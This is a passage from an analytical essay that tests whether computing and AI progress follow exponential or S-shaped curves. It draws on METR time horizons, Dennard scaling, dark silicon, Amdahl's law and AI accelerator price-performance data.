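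Asking what has been driving the growth may be more useful. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. That share can't exceed 100%, so the prediction is based on a limited resource, which Modis says a forecaster should identify. The post predicts slower growth but no final level, which seems about as much as the evidence allows.

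### Succession as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which one technology takes over from another. It divides the ability of an AI system into the base ability of the language model and the reasoning ability that developers have added through further training since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. If b is the base ability and r the reasoning ability, the horizon is:

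h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

Both b and r follow logistic curves, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

This model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 when both parts grew exponentially. METR's plain exponential had an error of only 340, although it describes the same kind of growth with fewer parameters. The eightfold difference between the two exponential models thus came from the fitting method, so the errors are weak evidence about which shape is right.

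A theorem in the same paper describes a product of k logistic curves with midpoints at equal intervals α, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is a logistic curve whose steepness and ceiling are both 1. Up to x = 0, the product grows roughly like exp(kx). From then until the last midpoint, it grows roughly like exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), which flattens steadily on a logarithmic graph. After the last midpoint, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

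When k S-curves are multiplied together, their percentage growth rates add. Each technology's curve contributes 1 at first and almost nothing once it is well past its midpoint, so the total falls from k to zero, by about 1 for each technology that runs out.

A product of logistic curves can have much more growth ahead of it than the growth-rate rule implies. For example, if four technologies have midpoints two units of time apart, their total growth rate halves, from 4 to 2, midway between the second and third midpoints. The product is then at about 0.9% of its ceiling and can still grow 113-fold, whereas a single logistic curve whose growth rate had halved could only double. Modis may be right that a series of technologies has a ceiling, but a forecaster who fits one logistic curve to the series could greatly underestimate that ceiling.

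The theorem assumes that all k technologies contribute to growth from the start and that no others can join, so it doesn't settle whether the exponential can continue. Kurzweil expects new technologies to keep arriving. The formula for the horizon allows for new arrivals, since the factor 1 + γ₂r adds nothing to growth until reasoning appears. A new factor of this kind could replace the growth lost from an old one, and growth would stay steady for as long as such factors kept appearing. Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off without another breakthrough as important as reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether one is likely.

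Forecasters have long fitted more than one S-curve to the same data. *Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) presents a model for systems with two phases of logistic growth, which may overlap or follow each other. The model describes records such as Toronto's two waves of SARS well. But each added curve has its own ceiling, steepness and midpoint, which makes the past easier to fit without revealing anything about the next phase, and the forecaster still has to decide how many phases there will be.

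### Test scores that stop at 100%

Many graphs of AI progress have a ceiling simply because no system can answer more than 100% of the questions on a test. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes people who draw exponential curves through such scores. In one graph of scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, the exponential rises to 100% and then abruptly turns flat. The criticism is correct, since an exponential can't describe a score with a maximum. But an S-shaped curve of test scores doesn't show that the ability being tested is leveling off.

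Item-response theory, a method for designing and scoring exams, explains why. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−c(θ − b)))

The constant c describes how sharply the question separates weak test takers from strong ones. If θ rises by the same amount every year indefinitely, the score on questions of equal difficulty follows a logistic curve over time, with a ceiling of 100%. But the odds of a correct answer, P/(1 − P), equal exp(c(θ − b)) and grow exponentially without limit.

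Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses this method to put several mathematics tests on one scale. When systems approach 100% on an easy test, harder tests can still distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index does the same with a wider range of tests. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Such an index has no built-in maximum, but it can measure progress only while people keep writing harder tests.

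The index can rise at a steady rate while time horizons grow exponentially. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons to get an approximately straight line. The same progress can therefore look exponential or linear, depending on the scale. Time horizons are easier to interpret than index points because they are measured in minutes and hours of human work, but a longer task isn't always proportionally harder for an AI system.

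Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They replaced the line with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's did, especially for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

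Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. After rescaling, their estimates of ability match the logarithms of those horizons almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 0.996. But the longest tasks available take people about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the same relation should hold for longer ones. If difficulty rose more steeply beyond that point, horizons would start to level off even while the systems kept improving at the same pace, and if it rose more slowly, horizons would rise sharply without any breakthrough.

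## What stopped when Dennard scaling ended

Computer chips have a much longer record than AI systems, and one measure of their progress, clock speed, has leveled off. It rose by almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003 and has hardly risen since, because voltage could no longer be lowered and faster chips would have overheated.

### How shrinking kept chips cool

A MOSFET is a transistor that acts as a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through the rest of it. Switching it requires charging or discharging the gate, which takes time and energy. Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers divide every dimension of the transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k.

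A gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer beneath it. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. Voltage and current also fall by k. The switching delay is capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls by k too. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses k² times less. But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

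A new generation of chips typically had a k of about 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors per unit of area:

| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, voltage, current | ÷ k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | ÷ k | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | ÷ k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | ÷ k² | 0.51 |
| Energy per switching operation | ÷ k³ | 0.36 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × k² | 1.96 |
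| Power per unit of area | none | 1 |

A chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and can do up to 2.7 times as much work on the same power. Over several decades, this saved a great deal of power. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors and used around half a watt, according to González's *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018). At the same power per transistor, the 20 billion transistors in Apple's M2 chip of 2022 would need more than 4 megawatts.

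Dennard's rules explain only part of the rise in clock speed. Under these rules, circuits become 1.4 times faster when the transistor count doubles, whereas Kurzweil assumed they become twice as fast. Clock speeds almost doubled every two years because designers also divided each instruction into more and shorter steps. Horowitz (2014) found that since the mid-1980s, basic circuits had become about 100 times faster, while single processors had become more than 3,000 times faster on actual programs. Better processor design probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of 30. Improvements in design didn't have to end when Dennard scaling did.

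### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the gate voltage passes a certain threshold. Even below the threshold a small current leaks through, and this leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls:

leakage ∝ exp(−V_T / (n v))

Here V_T is the threshold voltage and n is a constant, at least 1, set by the transistor's design. The thermal voltage, v, depends only on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't change it. At room temperature v is about 0.026 volts, so lowering the threshold by 0.06 volts can raise the leakage as much as tenfold.

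Dennard and colleagues noted this problem in 1974, but it hardly mattered until later because early transistors leaked so little. Dividing a threshold of 0.4 volts by 1.4, for example, lowers it to 0.29 volts and raises each transistor's leakage up to 80-fold. Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2026) report in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook on processors, that by 2011 designers aimed to keep leakage to 25% of a chip's power. In some fast chips it reached 50%.

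A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, so lowering the supply voltage alone would have made chips slower. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to just under 1 volt in twenty years, and then stalled there. The Shape of Code mentions a second limit, the insulating layer under the gate, which had become so thin that current leaked through it as well.

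The consequences follow from the formula for the power that switching takes per unit of area:

P = N C V² f

Power per unit of area, P, is proportional to NCV²f, where N is the number of transistors per unit of area, C the capacitance of each, V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Under Dennard's rules, each generation multiplies N by k² and f by k, and divides C by k and V² by k², so P doesn't change. If k is 1.4 and V stays fixed while the other quantities change as before, P almost doubles with each generation. At that rate, a 100-watt chip of 2004 would have needed about 2,900 watts after five generations. Even at a constant clock speed, P would have risen by a factor of k, or 40%, per generation.

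Chipmakers had never followed the rules exactly. Over many generations they lowered the voltage only in proportion to the square root of the transistor's length. With clock speed rising by k, power per unit of area then grows by k per generation. This was acceptable while chips ran cool. Intel's 80386, introduced in 1985, used about 2 watts. A recent Intel server chip uses 270, which is near the limit of what air cooling can handle for a chip about 2.5 centimeters on a side. The end of Dennard scaling was therefore less sudden than the usual date of 2004 suggests. Chipmakers had been using up spare cooling capacity for years, and it ran out at about the time the voltage stopped falling.

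### What happened to clock speeds and single processors

*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) recounts that Intel canceled its fastest single-processor designs in May 2004. Like its competitors, Intel began to put several processors, called cores, on each chip instead. They did this because a slower core can run at a lower voltage, and according to the power formula, if voltage and clock speed fall together, power falls with the cube of the speed. Two cores at 79% of the original speed use as much power as one core at full speed, but can do almost 1.6 times as much work. This works only for programs that can use both cores at once, and only until the voltage gets too close to the threshold.

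Clock speeds stopped rising almost immediately. Hennessy and colleagues plot the clock speed of each year's highest-performing processor. An Intel chip from 2003 and one from 2022 both ran at 3.2 gigahertz. The newer chip can reach 5.1 gigahertz for short periods, but even these temporary speeds rose by only about 2% a year from 2011 to 2022. If clock speeds had kept growing at the earlier rate of 40% a year, a chip would have reached about 1,900 gigahertz by 2022.

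Performance on actual programs continued to improve, because designers added faster memory and larger caches, which keep frequently used data on the chip. The textbook measures this with SPEC, a widely used set of test programs. The 2026 edition gives a much higher recent growth rate than Hennessy and Patterson (2019) gave in the previous one:

| Period | Growth per year, 2019 edition | Growth per year, 2026 edition | Doubling time at the 2026 rate |
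|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | just under 12% | 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 3.5% | 9% | 8 years |

At the rates in the 2026 edition, performance grew about 14-fold between 2003 and 2021. If it had continued to grow by 52% a year, it would have grown almost 1,900-fold. This huge shortfall would seem to be a good case for inferring a ceiling from a falling growth rate.

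The figures in the 2019 edition imply that the growth rate of single-processor performance had fallen by 92%. If performance followed a logistic curve, it would then have been at 92% of its ceiling, with only 9% more growth to come. Hennessy and Patterson put the total improvement since 1978 at about 50,000-fold, so the ceiling would have been about 54,500 times the 1978 level. The 2026 edition reports a 90,000-fold improvement, about 65% above that ceiling.

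Some of this increase may come from how the textbook measures performance. The fastest results since 2007 used software that automatically divides a program among several cores, and the typical number of cores rose from four in the 2019 edition to as many as eight in the 2026 edition. SPEC also replaced its test programs in 2017, so the textbook has to convert between old and new scores. A single core may well have improved less than the two totals suggest.

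Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) also shows continued growth. It uses SPEC scores for typical desktop computers, not only the fastest. Their performance grew by about 26% a year in the 1990s, 14% a year on the versions of SPEC introduced in 2000 and 2007, and 10.5% a year on the 2017 version. By the growth-rate rule, these figures would put performance at 57% of its ceiling, compared with 79% using the 2026 textbook's rates. A forecaster could therefore have expected performance to rise by anything from 9% to 75% before reaching its ceiling, depending on which analysis of the same family of tests they used.

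Recent chips show no sign of a ceiling either. In MacRumors' *M5 Chip Achieves Impressive Feat in 14-Inch MacBook Pro Speed Test* (2025), Apple's M5 has a single-core score 13% higher than that of the M4, in a Mac introduced about a year earlier. In August 2026, Apple (2026) claimed that its new M6 had the fastest single-threaded performance in the world. One company's chips are weak evidence for a general trend, and the M6 also shows how slow progress has become. Apple says it is up to 2.4 times as fast as the M1 of 2020 on multi-core work, a doubling every four or five years.

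Some engineers had said much earlier, around 2011, that growth in single-threaded performance was ending. Preshing reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted growth of 19% a year and later put the actual figure closer to 5%. Chuck Moore of AMD presented a graph in which performance had begun to fall. The textbook's figures for that time still show growth of 12% to 23% a year, though the automatic use of several cores may explain part of the difference.

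A single logistic curve doesn't fit this history well. Its growth rate can only fall, but growth in single-processor performance rose from about 25% a year to 52% a year in 1986. Hennessy and colleagues attribute this mainly to simpler instruction sets and to designs that execute several instructions at once. Executing more instructions at once reached its limits at about the time Dennard scaling ended. A modern core may work on 60 instructions at once, and about 15 of them are branches, where the next step depends on a result that isn't available yet. The core has to predict the result and discard its work if the prediction is wrong. To get all 15 right 90% of the time, it would have to predict each one correctly 99.3% of the time, and few programs are that predictable.

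The slowdown after 2003 thus combined the end of two improvements, one in transistors and one in processor design. This is much closer to the product of S-curves described earlier than to a single S-curve, which helps explain why growth continued when, by the simple rule, it should have been nearly over.

### Dark silicon and energy efficiency

A full chip needs 1.4 times as much power with each generation if the voltage stays the same, even at a fixed clock speed. If the chip's power can't increase, only 71% of its transistors can work at full speed after one generation, 51% after two and 19% after five. Engineers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon."

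Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues made the best-known forecast in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011). They expected that 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to stay off in the upcoming 22-nanometer generation, and more than half in the 8-nanometer generation. They also calculated that ordinary parallel programs would run only 7.9 times as fast by 2024, compared with 32 times if speed doubled with each of the five generations.

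The forecast was right about the constraint. Hennessy and colleagues write that it is now easy to design a processor with more transistors than it can switch on at once. Processors turn off the clock in parts that aren't in use, and some also cut the power to those parts to stop leakage. The same limit affects clock speeds. Until 2016, the fastest processors could temporarily run about 10% above their normal speed. Since then the margin has grown to between 30% and 80%, because a chip can run a few cores much faster than all of them.

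It is harder to check whether half of a modern chip is dark, because the unused part changes from moment to moment and designers can slow the whole chip down instead of switching some of it off. They also use the space for memory and for specialized circuits that work only part of the time. Some chipmakers have also exceeded the fixed power limit that the forecast assumed. Intel and Nvidia have announced chips that use nearly 1,000 watts and need liquid cooling. Dark silicon therefore made further performance gains require more energy and equipment, but it didn't set a firm limit on performance.

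Gains in energy efficiency slowed for the same reason. Under Dennard's rules, the energy per switching operation falls by a factor of k³ each generation, so with a new generation every two years, efficiency doubles about every 16 or 17 months. The actual trend was close to this, with performance per joule doubling about every 18 months, according to the encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling*. This trend is called Koomey's law, after the researcher Jonathan Koomey, who later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000.

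With a fixed voltage, the energy per operation falls only by k, so shrinking transistors would double efficiency about every four years. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled roughly every two years. If those chips followed the same two-year cycle, shrinking would account for only about half of their progress, and better design would have to supply the rest. Engineers thus replaced some, but not all, of the efficiency gains lost when Dennard scaling ended.

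### Transistor counts, memory and cost

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing after Dennard scaling ended. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, and one of the company's processors had 1.17 billion in 2010. The count therefore doubled about every 25 months in the same decade that clock speeds leveled off. Engineers could still make transistors smaller, but no longer got the full gain in speed and energy efficiency from doing so.

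Transistor counts in ordinary processors have grown more slowly since then. Hennessy and colleagues compare the 2010 processor, which had 1.17 billion transistors, with Apple's M2 of 2022, which had 20 billion. They expected 106 billion under Moore's law and conclude that the M2 fell short by a factor of five. But six doublings from 1.17 billion give 75 billion, so the shortfall is closer to a factor of four. The M2's count still represents a doubling about every 35 months.

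The result also depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, a much larger chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, slightly above the two-year trend. The previous edition of the textbook found an even bigger shortfall, a factor of ten, by comparing the 2010 processor with a later one that had 1.75 billion transistors. But the later chip was half the size of the 2010 processor, so its transistors were about three times as dense. Moore's law has slowed, but comparing different kinds of chips can greatly exaggerate the slowdown.

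Chipmakers can add transistors by making chips larger instead of shrinking the transistors, but each transistor then costs more. A silicon wafer has a few defects scattered over it, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. In an example from Hennessy and colleagues, a wafer yields 427 working chips that measure 1 centimeter on a side, but only 109 that measure 1.5 centimeters. The larger chip has 2.25 times the area and costs almost four times as much, so each transistor on it costs about 1.7 times as much. Manufacturing equipment also limits a single chip to about 8.5 square centimeters.

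Progress in memory has slowed more than progress in processors. The capacity of a DRAM chip, used for a computer's main memory, used to quadruple every three years. Chips with 8 gigabits were on sale in 2014, followed by 16 gigabits in 2019 and 24 gigabits in 2023, so the quadrupling to 32 gigabits will have taken at least ten years. The memory cells inside processors also stopped shrinking for a time. The chipmaker TSMC used cells of about 0.021 square micrometers in both its 5-nanometer process and one of its 3-nanometer processes. When the cells don't shrink, adding more of this memory takes up more of the processor's area, even if the other transistors become smaller.

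The cost of a transistor matters most for Kurzweil's claim, because price-performance depends on it directly. Hennessy (2020) lists slower progress in cost per transistor among the changes facing the industry, and notes that designers pay even for transistors they don't use. If the cost stopped falling, a dollar would buy the same number of transistors every year, and price-performance could improve only if engineers got more work out of each one. Faster clocks used to provide much of that extra work, but since 2004 it has had to come mainly from more parallel or specialized designs.

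Clock speed is the clearest S-shaped curve in this record. Modis and Kurzweil both allow for such curves within a paradigm, so the end of rising clock speeds counts against Kurzweil only if other designs failed to make up for it in price-performance.

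## Whether parallel and specialised chips carried the trend on

When clock speeds leveled off, chipmakers turned to parallel chips, which do many calculations at once, and to accelerators, which do one kind of calculation very efficiently. Neither could replace faster clocks for every program, but both suit neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, unusually well. Price-performance for these networks has kept growing exponentially, though it doubles about every 21 months, which is slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil expected.

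### Amdahl's law

A parallel chip divides a program among many processors, but some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how strictly those steps limit the gain. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel on N processors, the program speeds up by a factor of:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one processor and 95% of its work can run in parallel. The other 5% takes 5 minutes no matter how many processors the chip has, so the program can never run more than 20 times as fast.

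| Processors | Running time, minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 |

Amdahl's law can produce exactly the curve that Modis describes. If chipmakers increase the number of processors exponentially, so that N = exp(at), the formula becomes:

S = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t0)))

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of M = 1/(1 − f), and it reaches its midpoint when N = f/(1 − f). With 95% parallel work, the midpoint comes at 19 processors. A count that started at one and doubled every two years would reach 19 in about eight and a half years. A forecaster can calculate the ceiling long before growth slows, but the ceiling applies only to one program doing a job of fixed size. Users can also give a parallel chip a bigger job. A weather model with a finer grid, for example, has much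 more parallel work but often little more sequential work, which raises f and therefore the ceiling.

### Why neural networks suit parallel chips

Neural networks have few of the branches that slow down ordinary programs. Most of their computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns gives a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products. No result depends on another, so a chip can work on all of them at once. The calculation takes a billion multiplications but has only two million input numbers, so the chip can use each number 1,000 times after fetching it from memory.

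Graphics processing units (GPUs), first sold for drawing images, already worked in parallel. They apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, and *What Every Computer Scientist Needs To Know About Parallelization* (2025) explains that this makes them effective for matrix operations.

Developers also divide the training of a large neural network among thousands of GPUs. By Amdahl's law, 10,000 chips reach half their ideal speed-up only if no more than about 0.01% of the work is sequential. Training is close enough to fully parallel because each chip can process different examples, or a different slice of the same matrix. The chips have to exchange results after every batch of examples, so the connections between them matter almost as much as the chips.

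Using a trained language model is harder to do in parallel. The model can read a question all at once, but it writes the answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each token the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and with a single user it uses each weight in only one multiplication. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, which gives more tokens per dollar but doesn't speed up any single user's answer. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Bill Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, said its current systems produce around 250 tokens per second for each user. He hopes to reach 2,500 to 5,000, which will take faster memory and shorter delays in communication between chips.

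### Why a specialized chip uses less energy

For each calculation, a general-purpose processor also has to fetch and decode an instruction, collect the numbers and often predict which instruction comes next. According to Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, adding two 16-bit integers takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but an ARM A15 processor uses about 250 picojoules on the whole instruction, about 8,000 times as much. A chip that does only one kind of calculation can leave out most of this extra work.

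Reading from memory also uses a lot of energy. In an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one such number from a small memory on the chip takes 5 picojoules, and reading it from a separate memory chip takes 640. An accelerator saves energy by keeping each number close to the multipliers and using it many times.

Chips that achieve these savings are less flexible. *21st Century Computer Architecture* (2016) estimates that accelerators can be orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than general-purpose chips, but only for narrow classes of problems. An accelerator also has to recover its high design cost within that narrow market.

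Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the best-known early case. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) analyzes its performance in the company's data centers. According to *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019), Google designed the chip because speech recognition alone would have forced it to double its data centers if it had kept using ordinary processors. The TPU multiplies 8-bit integers in a large grid, and each number passes from one multiplier to the next, so the chip reads it from memory once and uses it many times.

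The TPU ran neural networks up to 80 times more energy-efficiently than ordinary processors. It used a 28-nanometer process, which Nvidia had used since 2012, so newer transistors can't explain the gain. If efficiency doubled every two years, an 80-fold improvement would take more than 12 years. But a company can make this jump only once, because the next TPU has to improve on a chip that already leaves out the unnecessary work.

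### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally calculated that the performance of a single Nvidia chip on neural networks grew 1,000-fold in about ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. That is a doubling every year, just as Kurzweil predicted for price-performance. By 2026 Dally was reporting a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. He attributes it to the following sources:

| Source of the gain | Factor in the 2023 account | Factor in the 2026 account |
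|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | About 13 (implied by the total) |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 2 |
| Two chips sold as one | None | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Dally speaks for the company that sells these chips, and his comparison favours it. The K20X figure counts 32-bit operations, while the H100 figure counts 8-bit operations and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Excluding the skipped operations reduces the speedup from 1,000-fold to about 500-fold.

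The individual factors are plausible, however. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits in both cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 should therefore cut it by a factor of about 16. In Dally's table of energy use, a 32-bit multiplication takes about 18 times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

Complex instructions spread the energy used for fetching and decoding over more arithmetic. On a GPU, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and one addition with 16-bit numbers together take 1.5. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that does 64 multiplications and 64 additions at once, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for fetching and decoding. The energy per multiplication or addition fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a factor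 of 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5.

The manufacturing process contributed little. Dally notes that the spacing of wires on a chip shrank slightly less than threefold between the 28-nanometer and 4-nanometer processes, and performance per watt rose about threefold. Under Dennard's rules, the energy per operation would have fallen with the cube of the shrinkage, or by a factor of up to 27. Design therefore had to improve efficiency about ninefold just to match Dennard scaling.

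Sparsity gives its factor of two only if developers prepare the network for it. Many weights are close to zero, so developers can set two of every four to exactly zero, which lets the chip skip them, and retrain the network to make up for the lost accuracy.

Several of these gains are nearly used up. Dally says instruction overhead is now about 11%, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about 12%. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already work with 4-bit numbers, and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Even four bits took some ingenuity, with Blackwell giving every group of 16 numbers its own scale, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. Nvidia's engineers also found that cutting off extreme values makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

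Dally points out that a method called arithmetic coding can store symbols in less than one bit each on average. If 90% of a long list of ones and zeros are zeros, for example, arithmetic coding needs only about 0.47 bits per entry. This reduces memory use and data transfer, but the chip usually has to decode the numbers before it can multiply them.

An experimental Nvidia accelerator gives some idea of how much energy smaller number formats could still save. It uses 47% of its energy for arithmetic and the rest for handling data. If 4-bit chips have similar proportions, switching to 1-bit numbers would cut the energy for arithmetic to about a sixteenth and the energy for data to about a quarter, leaving the total at about a sixth. Together with the remaining instruction overhead, that comes to less than three doublings, and a 1-bit network would probably need more weights to stay accurate.

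This looks much like the product of S-curves described earlier, in which each improvement eventually runs out and growth continues only if new ones arrive. Dally admits that engineers have already made the easy gains in number formats, but he sees room for several more doublings. He is working on logarithmic numbers, for example, which reduce the largest rounding error of a 4-bit format from 13% to 9% and turn multiplication into addition.

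His account also supports the view that steady growth takes a lot of effort. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt writes that each processor now requires new ideas, whereas engineers could once rely on smaller transistors. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Without the same figure for earlier GPUs, though, we can't tell how quickly the effort has grown.

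### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in 2019 that specialized chips would soon run out of improvements, a limit they called the accelerator wall. There are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a fixed number of transistors, so once transistors stop improving, designers will approach the best possible arrangement.

To estimate how close it was, they modeled what transistors alone contribute, using data sheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs. They divided each chip's total gain by the gain expected from its transistors and credited the rest to specialization. In one comparison, Bitcoin mining chips became 510 times faster per unit of area, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and specialization for only 1.7.

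They then projected how much further each application could improve with a 5-nanometer process, which they expected to be the last:

| Application | Past gain in performance | Gain from specialization | Further gain in performance | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 64-fold | None | 3- to 130-fold | 1.2- to 14-fold |
| Video games on GPUs | 16-fold | 1- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 2.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
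| Neural networks on reprogrammable chips | 22.5-fold | Up to 6-fold | 2.1- to 3.4-fold | 2.7- to 3.5-fold |
| Bitcoin mining | 600-fold | About 2-fold | 2- to 20-fold | 1.4- to 5-fold |

Chipmakers have already moved past the 5-nanometer process to 3 nanometers. The projection for neural networks also looks too low. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 could do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its 5-nanometer H100 can do about 1,000 trillion, an eightfold gain that doesn't depend on smaller number formats or skipping zeros. The comparison is indirect, because the forecast was for reprogrammable chips rather than GPUs, and GPUs have also come to use more power. But it suggests that Fuchs and Wentzlaff set the limit too low for a young field.

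They had only four years of data on neural networks, and in a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, they wrote that specialization was still bringing gains in deep learning. Their argument was strongest for older applications such as video decoding, where designers had settled on similar chips. They also noticed that designers build specialized chips for an application when it is stable and well understood, which is also when the fewest improvements are left to find.

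Dally gives transistors far less credit than Fuchs and Wentzlaff do, partly because the chips perform different calculations. Bitcoin mining requires one fixed function, so designers can't use less precise numbers or skip steps, as they can with neural networks. Another reason is that Fuchs and Wentzlaff count the extra transistors on a newer chip as a physical improvement, while Dally measures the manufacturing process only by performance per watt. With their method, transistors would probably account for more of Nvidia's gain than the factor of three he gives.

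Wentzlaff has since revised the forecast to allow for further shrinking. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models eight future generations of manufacturing, starting from 3 nanometers, and predicts that engineers will need ever larger chips to match past gains in performance. By the last generation, chip area would have to grow at least 78-fold, and manufacturing cost would rise at least 117-fold. If performance doubled with each generation, it would rise 256-fold, but at 117 times the cost, performance per dollar would only about double. In this forecast, the limit is therefore cost rather than performance, and Dally's account leaves out cost.

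### What a dollar buys

The estimate that performance per dollar grows by 49% a year comes from Epoch AI's data on 24 types of AI chip. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance in bit-operations, which are peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Under this measure, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long hasn't improved.

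Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Comparing only those two quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, somewhat less than the fitted 49%. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. These figures are limited evidence of a trend because they cover only three years and include one big change of product.

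A longer comparison gives a similar result, however. Nvidia's GB300 went on sale about nine years after the P100 and offers 37 times as much performance per dollar, which means a doubling about every 21 months. If the two peak figures refer to 4-bit and 16-bit numbers respectively, the GB300 does almost 150 times as many operations per dollar. The number format then determines whether these chips kept up with Kurzweil's more recent estimate:

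| Measure or forecast | Gain over nine years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations per dollar | 37-fold | 21 months |
| Operations per dollar, from 16-bit to 4-bit | About 150-fold | 15 months |
| Kurzweil's estimate from 2024 | About 110-fold | 16 months |
| Kurzweil's estimate from 2001 | About 500-fold | 12 months |

Neither measure reaches the annual doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, let alone the faster growth he expected to follow. A doubling every 21 months is also slower than the 11 to 14 months Nordhaus found for the 1980s to 2006, though it is within the 19 to 29 months he found for the decades before that. Accelerators have therefore kept up the usual postwar rate of improvement, but that rate has not continued to rise.

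Peak performance isn't the same as useful work, and chip prices aren't fully comparable. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. But Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit.

Actual performance can also grow faster than peak performance. Dally reports that better software sped up the H100 by a factor of 2.5 to 3 within six months. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak performance could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

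Energy efficiency has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which includes data from 2026, still reports growth of roughly 40% a year, the rate the organization found in 2024. The H100 can perform up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second per watt, and Meta's own accelerator, the MTIA, up to 2.1 trillion, according to Epoch AI.

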